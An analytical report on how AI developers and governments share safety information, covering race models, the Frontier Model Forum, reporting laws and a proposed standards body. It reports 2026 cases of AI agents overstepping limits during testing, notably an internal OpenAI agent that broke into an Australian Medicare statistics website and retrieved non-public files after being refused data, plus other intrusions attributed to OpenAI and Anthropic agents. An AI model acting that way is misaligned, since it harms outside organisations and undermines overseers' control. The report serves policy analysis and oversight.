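Suppose a shared method halves the slowdown from precautions, so that complete safety slows an actor down by 0.5 instead of 1. This has the same effect on the risk as doubling μ, because capability now matters twice as much relative to cutting corners. Starting from μ = 2, the risk falls from 38% to 21% if capabilities are public and from 30% to 8% if they are private. Sharing the method makes the developers better off in both cases, but they are still worse off if they also reveal their capabilities.

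The calculation assumes that the method doesn't make anyone's model more capable and that developers use it on technology they would have released anyway. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that the second assumption can fail. If states are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can lead states to use them, which cancels some or all of the benefit. A developer with a better method for preventing misuse might likewise release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

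## What do AI developers tell one another?

In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies such as banks or electricity suppliers tell each other about computer attacks they have seen. The members compete for customers but face the same attackers, so these centres are the nearest precedent for sharing between AI developers.

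### Free riding in cybersecurity

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled this kind of sharing in 2003 and found that companies that share security information each spend less on security, because each can use what the others have learned. Overall security may rise or fall, but each company can spend less to reach the level of security it would have chosen alone. However, each also has a reason to take the others' information and give nothing back.

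Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies each need 12 units of security knowledge, that each unit costs 1 to produce, and that half of what one company learns is useful to the other. Working alone, each spends 12. If they share, each can spend 8, because its own 8 units and half of its partner's 8 add up to 12. But a company can spend even less if it stops contributing while its partner continues to share. The partner then has to produce all 12 units itself, and half of those are useful to the first company, which spends only 6. If both stop contributing, each spends 12 again.

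In 2005 Gal-Or and Ghose added competition for customers to the problem and reached a more hopeful result. In their model, sharing and spending on security encourage each other, and sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes. Better security makes customers more willing to buy, which eases the pressure to cut prices, and this helps most where competition is fierce. Large companies also gain more than small ones. Frontier AI models are fairly close substitutes and their makers are large, so the model suggests that rivalry doesn't have to stop developers from telling one another about security flaws. But it covers only information about preventing breaches, not facts that reveal how good a company's next product will be.

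The US government's own exchange has a poor record. Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016, lets companies and agencies send the Department of Homeland Security technical signs of attack, such as network addresses that attackers use, and receive other participants' contributions for free. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that few participants were contributing. A second report, in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

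The number of indicators is a crude measure of success, since an attacker can abandon a network address within hours. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain the fall, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force throughout those years and shields companies from liability when they share threat indicators in the ways it sets out. The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November for less than three months, then extended it again only to the end of September 2026, so a company designing a sharing system in early 2026 could not count on the protection after that.

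### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with each other. It does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff and lawyers from the member companies spent the previous year deciding what the agreement should cover. They also practiced by sharing material that was going to be public anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

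The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table is an inference from the Forum's examples.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, tampering with training data | How to repair its own model |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their routes of attack and the traces they leave | Whom to block and what to look for |
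| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and the ability of a model to act on its own | How far the sharer's models have advanced |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only to make AI safer or more secure. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, preparing for incidents, designing evaluations, strengthening safeguards and creating training data to close known safety gaps. This rule is easier to follow for a jailbreak than for a capability. A company can share a jailbreak with only its security team, but it can't easily stop its managers from planning differently once they know that a rival's model can carry out a cyberattack unaided.

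In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had successfully shared the information covered by the agreement and had used it to improve the safety and security of their models. The May brief repeats the claim. The Forum has also drawn on the shared material to write guidance on prompts that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes, such as some questions about biology. It plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

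Neither document gives the number of warnings members have sent, a breakdown by category or company, or the time members waited before sharing. The February update gives security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples of what members shared. None of these is clearly a capability of concern. Outsiders cannot tell whether members have exchanged dozens of warnings about dangerous capabilities or none, because the Forum has not published the agreement or any figures on its use.

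If the members have shared only flaws and fixes, that could even be safer. In the models of AI races, a shared safety method lowered the risk of disaster, while news that a rival was close behind often raised it. But the members would miss some useful warnings. If a developer heard that another company's model had begun to give real help with a biological weapon, it would know to test its own models for the same ability. Such a warning could be useful without including the other company's scores or release plans, so it needn't reveal exactly how far ahead anyone is.

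### Sharing against an outside rival

The best-documented exchange through the Forum concerns copying by competitors. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation is training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but the three companies object when others distill theirs in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

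The companies had a lot of money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the findings. The three companies can measure suspicious requests to their own models, but they have not shown how much of China's progress depends on such distillation.

There is also a safety argument. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a committee of the US House of Representatives that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model openly, criminals can use it without worrying that anyone will cut them off. So the exchange may well serve the Forum's purpose, but it also protects members' sales, and the two benefits are hard to separate.

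Free riding is probably a smaller problem here than in the earlier example. A copier that OpenAI blocks can turn to Anthropic's model and still produce a cheap competitor to both. OpenAI therefore gains when Anthropic's defences improve, so it has a reason to share what it knows even if it gets nothing in return. OpenAI also risks little by sharing, since details of a copier's accounts and requests reveal almost nothing about OpenAI's next model.

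This case fits the idea that companies share more readily when they have a common outside rival, but it doesn't prove it, because companies also lose little by sharing this kind of information. They might be just as willing to exchange details of a criminal who competes with nobody. The Forum's members had agreed to share information about jailbreaks and threats a year before the reports about copying, so an agreement doesn't require a common competitor. Even with one, the exchange was limited, according to Hindustan Times' sources, because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed.

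Outsiders also consider commercial motives when judging requests for more cooperation. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, accepts that many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere. But he thinks the leading American companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, just as they are seeking money from investors. A joint defence against copying also helps protect these companies from that competition.

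### Did anyone warn the others in 2026?

Private warnings are most useful when several developers are making the same mistake. Four developers seem to have done so in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during testing. All four developers' cases came to light between July and September.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April.

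If Anthropic had noticed its first case in the spring and told the other members, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own tests before July. Anthropic may not have noticed in time, may have known and kept quiet, or may have sent a warning that OpenAI failed to act on. The public evidence does not show which happened. The Frontier Model Forum's publications don't either, since the latest of the three updates listed in its *FMF Information Sharing* dates from 12 May.

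More cases became public in the autumn. The table adds those from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) where the date of the event is at least roughly known.

| Developer | System affected and date | Became public | Disclosed first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | 30 July | Anthropic |
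| Not established | Canada's national library and archive, 28 May and 9 June (attempts that apparently failed) | 28 September | Transluce, a research group |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police website, 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | GitHub, a platform for software developers, summer | 23 October | Anthropic |

According to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Transluce thought the Canadian attempts resembled other activity it had traced to OpenAI's agents. It did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

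The attack on Hugging Face became public three days after it ended because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it. Anthropic disclosed the incident involving the Philadelphia police website 83 days after it happened, and the first Canadian attempt became public after about four months. Such delays matter because other developers keep running tests in the meantime. A warning in late July about the Philadelphia case could have helped any company whose models practise on live websites.

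The developers may have been slow to disclose partly because they had so much to examine. In late September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that these companies included OpenAI and Anthropic. The number doesn't show how much serious harm remains hidden, because most of the incidents could be trivial or repeats of the same fault. But it far exceeds the number of publicly known cases, which makes it more likely that the companies simply hadn't noticed some of their own incidents.

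Public disclosure may have partly substituted for private sharing. Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, by which time every developer had a strong reason to search its own records. The timing is consistent with one company's embarrassment prompting another's review, although Anthropic may have started looking earlier. No law required either company to tell its competitors, since the legal duties to report such incidents are owed to governments.

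### What competition law allows

Companies often cite competition law as a reason for caution. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge an exchange of information between competitors by its effect on competition, rather than treating it as illegal in itself. They are most suspicious when a few large sellers exchange current or planned prices, because this can help them keep prices high without an explicit deal. The frontier AI industry has few large sellers, so these companies have some reason to be careful.

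The Justice Department has long had few objections to companies sharing technical security information. In 2000 it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. The antitrust authorities' 2014 statement extended the same reasoning to other industries. The 2015 Act went further by exempting the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law, as long as companies do it to protect against cyber threats and don't use it to fix prices or divide markets.

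The department's statements describe how it intends to enforce the law, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. In December 2024 the department and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them at the time, so companies had less guidance on plans outside cybersecurity. In June 2026 Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what AI companies may share under antitrust law, particularly about distillation.

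How well founded the fear is depends on what the companies want to share.

- A jailbreak or the traces of an attack carry little risk, because they closely resemble what the authorities have accepted for more than two decades.
- A dangerous capability is harder to classify. A bare warning that models can now do something harmful is close to a security notice, but detailed scores for an unreleased model are closer to a company's strategic plans.
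- A joint decision to block a company suspected of copying goes beyond exchanging information. Several large suppliers would be refusing to deal with a competitor, and that competitor could argue that they were protecting their profits.
- An agreement to delay new models restricts what companies sell. Competition law exists largely to prevent such restrictions, so the fear is best founded here, even if the delay would make people safer.

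Antitrust law is therefore a weak explanation for silence about flaws, though a better one for silence about capabilities. The companies' behaviour suggests that the law is not an absolute barrier. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Lehane thought collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an antitrust exemption. If a company can set the legal risk aside under public pressure, perhaps it could have done so earlier. But lawyers may still have limited what the three companies discussed.

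Kitson describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to reduce this uncertainty through a limited exemption covering data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The senators reportedly attached it to a defence bill, but Kitson thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of the year. The three subjects match much of what the Forum's members already say they share. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems by mistake, that might count as a cyberattack, but deceptive behaviour by an agent inside its developer's own network would fit the exemption less easily.

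Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, are another legal worry besides competition law, and Meserole also asked for guidance on them. A detailed description of a model's dangerous ability might count as such technology, so a company could get into legal trouble for sharing one even if its competitors didn't object.

### The case for keeping the exchange narrow

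The Forum defends its narrow, confidential approach on practical grounds. If members send each other everything that might be relevant, the people who can fix a problem have to search for it among reports that lack context. If the categories are vague, it may be unclear who should receive a warning. A short list of serious risks lets the Forum bring together the technical teams that work on each one. In his testimony, Meserole likewise asked Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and to favour useful signals over volume.

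Much of this material could help someone cause harm if it spread, which is an obvious reason to keep it confidential. There is also some support for keeping the group small and closed, since the government's indicator exchange was open to almost everyone and attracted few contributors.

The Forum could still publish how many warnings its members sent in each category every year without describing any of them. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share a great deal or almost nothing. Because the Forum has only six members, an exact count of capability warnings might lead people to guess who had sent them, but the Forum could publish a range or combine several years.

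Critics have some grounds for suspecting the latter. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information, a technology news site, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern about a risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. This is one unnamed person's opinion about such bodies in general. The Forum has some achievements that don't depend on its confidential exchange. Meserole reported that it had allocated more than 10 million dollars to research on security and evaluations, and it has published a series of technical papers. These show that the organisation is active, but not that members give each other uncomfortable news.

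Meserole argued in his testimony that recent models' hacking abilities followed a trend that had been visible for about two years. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted from public test results that scores on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. Yet these models' abilities still surprised many policymakers. If he is right, policymakers' main problem was that they hadn't followed public information, and better sharing of secrets between companies would not have fixed that. But the Forum's founding mandate also includes sharing with governments, so their surprise suggests that the existing channels weren't working well either.

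Outsiders can also judge the companies by their written promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from lacking commitments that at least one competitor had made.

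These ratings cover whole safety policies, so a low score doesn't mean that a company shares little. Stelling and colleagues also warn that the documents may not reflect what companies do. But the weaknesses they found would make any promise to share hard to enforce. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. If a company promises to tell others about a dangerous capability "as appropriate", nobody can show that it broke the promise by staying silent. Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why.

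Several of the twelve companies also measured the risk from their own models relative to what competitors had already released. This gives them a reason to want information about rivals, but the information could make them less careful. Suppose a company plans to withhold a model that helps with cyberattacks, then learns that a competitor's model is just as helpful. Under a relative standard, its own model now adds less risk, so the company can justify releasing it. If every company reasons like this, they all end up with the standard of the least careful one. It is therefore safer to send a warning about a dangerous capability to a company whose limits don't depend on what others do.

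Outside evaluators could check whether a developer shares what it finds. But researchers say in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI is giving its embedded assessors narrow access.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would go beyond voluntary exchange. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body with US government backing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to go ahead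 without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The companies had first wanted federal involvement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's article, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

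The authority would support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors and work out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have made. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. These rules could fix some weaknesses in the Forum's system, because a common definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting would make it easier to notice when a developer hasn't reported one. But it isn't clear from reports so far whether the authority would share the incident reports with competitors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run its own tests. Some members wanted it to supplement the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which they considered under-resourced.

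The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is effective in large part because most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. That supervision also gives its rules some protection against antitrust claims. The companies' planned authority would have none of these advantages unless Congress or the government supplied them. Stan notes that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers.

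Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority could cover them later if their models reached its thresholds. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders could write standards that keep smaller competitors out. Meta already belongs to the Forum, so the new body could have stronger rules than the Forum but fewer of the companies whose incidents it most needs to hear about.

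No launch had been reported by early December 2026. In September, the working group was considering candidates for senior posts, including Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as scientific adviser, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list.

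## What do developers tell governments, and governments tell each other?

AI developers choose whether to share information with competitors, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report certain events to officials.

### Reporting laws and the White House Accord

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A model normally falls into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must test their models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice accept specific deadlines for reporting: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death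 and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of its release, including their evaluation results. European officials therefore receive these results even when nothing has gone wrong. The duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

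California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report "critical safety incidents" privately to the state and send it a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended late to largely follow California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

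The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and set up a board committee to receive the reports, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

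| Instrument | What a developer reports | Deadline | Recipient | Who else may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Deaths and other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches and evaluation results | 2 to 15 days for incidents, under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Other officials, under confidentiality rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
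| California SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by a model; risks from internal use | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; every three months for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | The governor, legislature and other agencies; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
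| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, through the office's yearly reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Findings of internal teams and outside auditors | None | A committee of the company's own board | Nobody by right | None |

The accord does not require its signatories to report anything to the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A careful board could still learn things from its auditors that its managers would have preferred to keep quiet, but it could withhold them from officials without breaking the accord.

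California's definition of an incident leaves out most warning signs. Three of its four triggers require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into a stranger's computer but did no lasting damage, the break-in would probably not qualify.

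The fines differ even more than the definitions. For a company with 20 billion dollars in yearly sales, the European maximum is 600 million dollars, while California's is 1 million per violation. A large developer could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, although a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might hurt it more. Companies may also have to report the same incident several times. Illinois is set to join California and New York with its SB 315, so they could face different forms and deadlines in three states and the EU.

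### Two designs for earlier warnings

Academic proposals for reporting tend to cover much more than disasters. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), co-written by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, suggests that a developer first sort its information into three groups. Information about development includes training methods, computing resources and planned uses. Information about risk includes evaluation results, incidents, near misses and signs of dangerous capabilities. Information about safeguards includes protection against misuse and the screening of staff and customers.

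The developer then sends everything to the government, but shares only the information on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Governments can order more tests or write rules, developers can change their own precautions, and the experts advise both. A developer receives other companies' reports only if it contributes its own, which discourages free riding.

This arrangement depends on separating information about risks from commercial secrets, and Kolt and colleagues admit that the two overlap. In their biology examples, developers report a general evaluation of a model's scientific skill only to the government, but share the results of tests for help with biological weapons with competitors as well. A competitor could guess much of the general evaluation from the weapons test results. In a close race, that might persuade it to cut corners on safety, so reporting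 to the government is safer than sharing with competitors.

Developers might refuse to share information about dangerous capabilities for four reasons, each of which has a partial remedy. Competitors could exploit commercially sensitive details, but limiting what they receive protects trade secrets. Bad news could damage a developer's reputation. Removing names helps, though readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran. A report could also expose a developer to lawsuits, but a legal safe harbour would shield it from liability that arises from reporting. Finally, a developer might take these risks only to find that its competitors had not. To show that it will keep taking part, each developer could pay a deposit in advance and get it back in instalments as long as it reports in good faith.

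An early-warning scheme proposed in June 2024 has the narrower aim of giving defenders as much time as possible once a model gains a capability that could be used for both attack and defence. It borrows from a practice in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

1. A finder reports the capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The finder could be the developer, an outside tester, an independent researcher or a whistleblower.
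2. The coordinator decides how serious the report is and sends it to the agency that handles that type of danger. A report on hacking would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
3. The agency checks the result, while the developer tightens security around the model.
4. The agency brings in others who can help, such as other AI companies, data-centre operators or firms that make DNA to order.
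5. Together they build defences before attackers learn of the capability or get hold of a model that has it.

In the scheme's example, a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. Officials and the company use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later, but it achieves very little. Defenders might now have less than a year, since two open models recently trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months. Reporting before release, as the developer in the example does, gives defenders some extra time, but a report filed on release day would leave them only months.

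The scheme addresses some reasons not to report that the other proposal leaves out. A developer may fear that its report will leak because government computers are less secure than its own. The test may also be illegal. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear weapons secrets could commit a crime by receiving them, and proving that a model can design a banned drug might involve making the drug. Employees and outside testers may have signed agreements not to talk, and those willing to report may not know whom to contact. Vague definitions can lead some companies to report too much, to avoid punishment for silence, and others too little, because they are unsure whether the legal protections apply.

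The cost would be small, at about 8 million dollars a year for an office of 15 people handling 100 to 1,000 reports. Both proposals were meant to build on a reporting rule in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching Australian medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time, mostly from emails and text messages released to parliament in November.

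| Period | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had an email about it, but the Prime Minister's office did not know | 9 |

The middle period may have been longer, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, possibly earlier. The breach turned up in a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI then emailed an address where the public reports security problems, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that waited nine days. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told,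 according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to report the breach. Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* says that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies currently decide whether to report such incidents. Australia's data breach law requires only the organisation that holds the data to report, and only when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing law, although the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

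The laws in the earlier table might not have helped either. Nobody was hurt, and the agent attacked a foreign website instead of deceiving its developer, so the breach doesn't seem to fit California's or New York's definition. The European code mentions cybersecurity breaches, but the victim was outside the EU and the model was unreleased.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed contacting those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said it had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information, and accepted that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The hearing established that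 OpenAI had known about the breach and waited, but the only evidence of its reason for waiting is its own account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company promised to notify victims immediately in future and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have cut OpenAI's 29 days to three, and the Prime Minister's office would have heard after 66 days instead of 92. Most of the remaining time would have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. A company can shorten that period only by watching its agents more closely, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives it no reason to do so.

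On 10 November Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Such reporting would cover the Medicare breach even though nobody was hurt. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations created no duty and set no start date, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes the result as a mandate. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

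Australia's government also withheld information about the case. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings. The emails became public only after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. They show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

### Why governments keep reports secret

A government may keep a report to itself to avoid embarrassment, but it may also have good security reasons. A report on a dangerous capability can help attackers. It can also show rival states how advanced a country's companies are, or how officials tested the model.

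A government may also want to use the capability. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Its National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and warned the company only in early 2017, after someone had stolen the agency's hacking tools. Attackers used the flaw that May to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. So a developer that reports a new method of attack to its government can't assume the government will warn everyone at risk.

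Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied a similar problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A state may know that another is secretly building nuclear weapons and want an international body to act, but sharing the evidence could expose a spy or reveal what the state's satellites can see. If the state expects the body to publish or leak the evidence, it may say nothing. Carnegie and Carson argue that the body can get more information by promising to keep it confidential. The body needs secure systems, staff who can analyse the evidence, and rules that keep the raw evidence from most members.

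The IAEA became better able to protect shared intelligence in the early 1990s. In February 1993, the United States showed the agency's board satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea at a closed meeting. Using data on such disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson found that better protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. It is hard to be sure how much the agency's security contributed, because it improved at about the same time as the Cold War ended and Iraq's hidden programme was discovered.

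Secret sharing also gives more influence to states with good intelligence, since they choose which violations to report to the body. Their intelligence can also be wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA concluded that documents purporting to show Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger, which the United States had passed on, were forgeries. The agency could determine this because it had its own experts and access to the evidence. A body that only stored states' secrets would have had to accept or ignore the documents.

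### What allies and rivals exchange

The nearest equivalent for AI is a network of government institutes that test models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

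The members have mostly exchanged testing methods. In their first joint exercise they ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and compared scores. Later exercises covered more languages, then AI agents, including how agents handle sensitive data. Comparing methods is useful because small differences in a test's set-up can change the result. Most of the reasons for withholding information also don't apply here, since publishing an open model's score reveals no company secrets.

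Smaller groups share more information. The British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, with the developers' agreement. This cooperation fits Carnegie and Carson's theory, because the two governments have decades of experience protecting each other's secrets. The arrangement also means that most of the network's members still depend on what the companies and those two governments decide to tell them.

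Rival governments have barely started sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that US and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December there was no public report that either government had used it, although a warning sent through it could well stay secret.

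Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the agent in June had broken into a Chinese ministry, China might have taken this for American espionage, and a quick message could have explained that it was a company's accident. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other immediately about any accident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. That agreement covered a narrow set of events, and neither side gained by hiding an event that the other might mistake for an attack.

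An AI incident is harder to explain convincingly, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident. The company's records might prove the claim, but they would also show the other side what the agent could do and how it got in. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off in weapons inspections. The channel is therefore most likely to work for incidents where the victim already has most of the evidence. It gives neither side much reason to reveal a dangerous capability that the other knows nothing about.

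### Does a legal duty end withholding?

A duty to report removes one of developers' best excuses for silence, that their competitors are silent too. In Kolt and colleagues' terms, it solves the coordination problem among developers. This may be partly why OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Such support is also easy to offer after a scandal, especially before anyone has written the rules.

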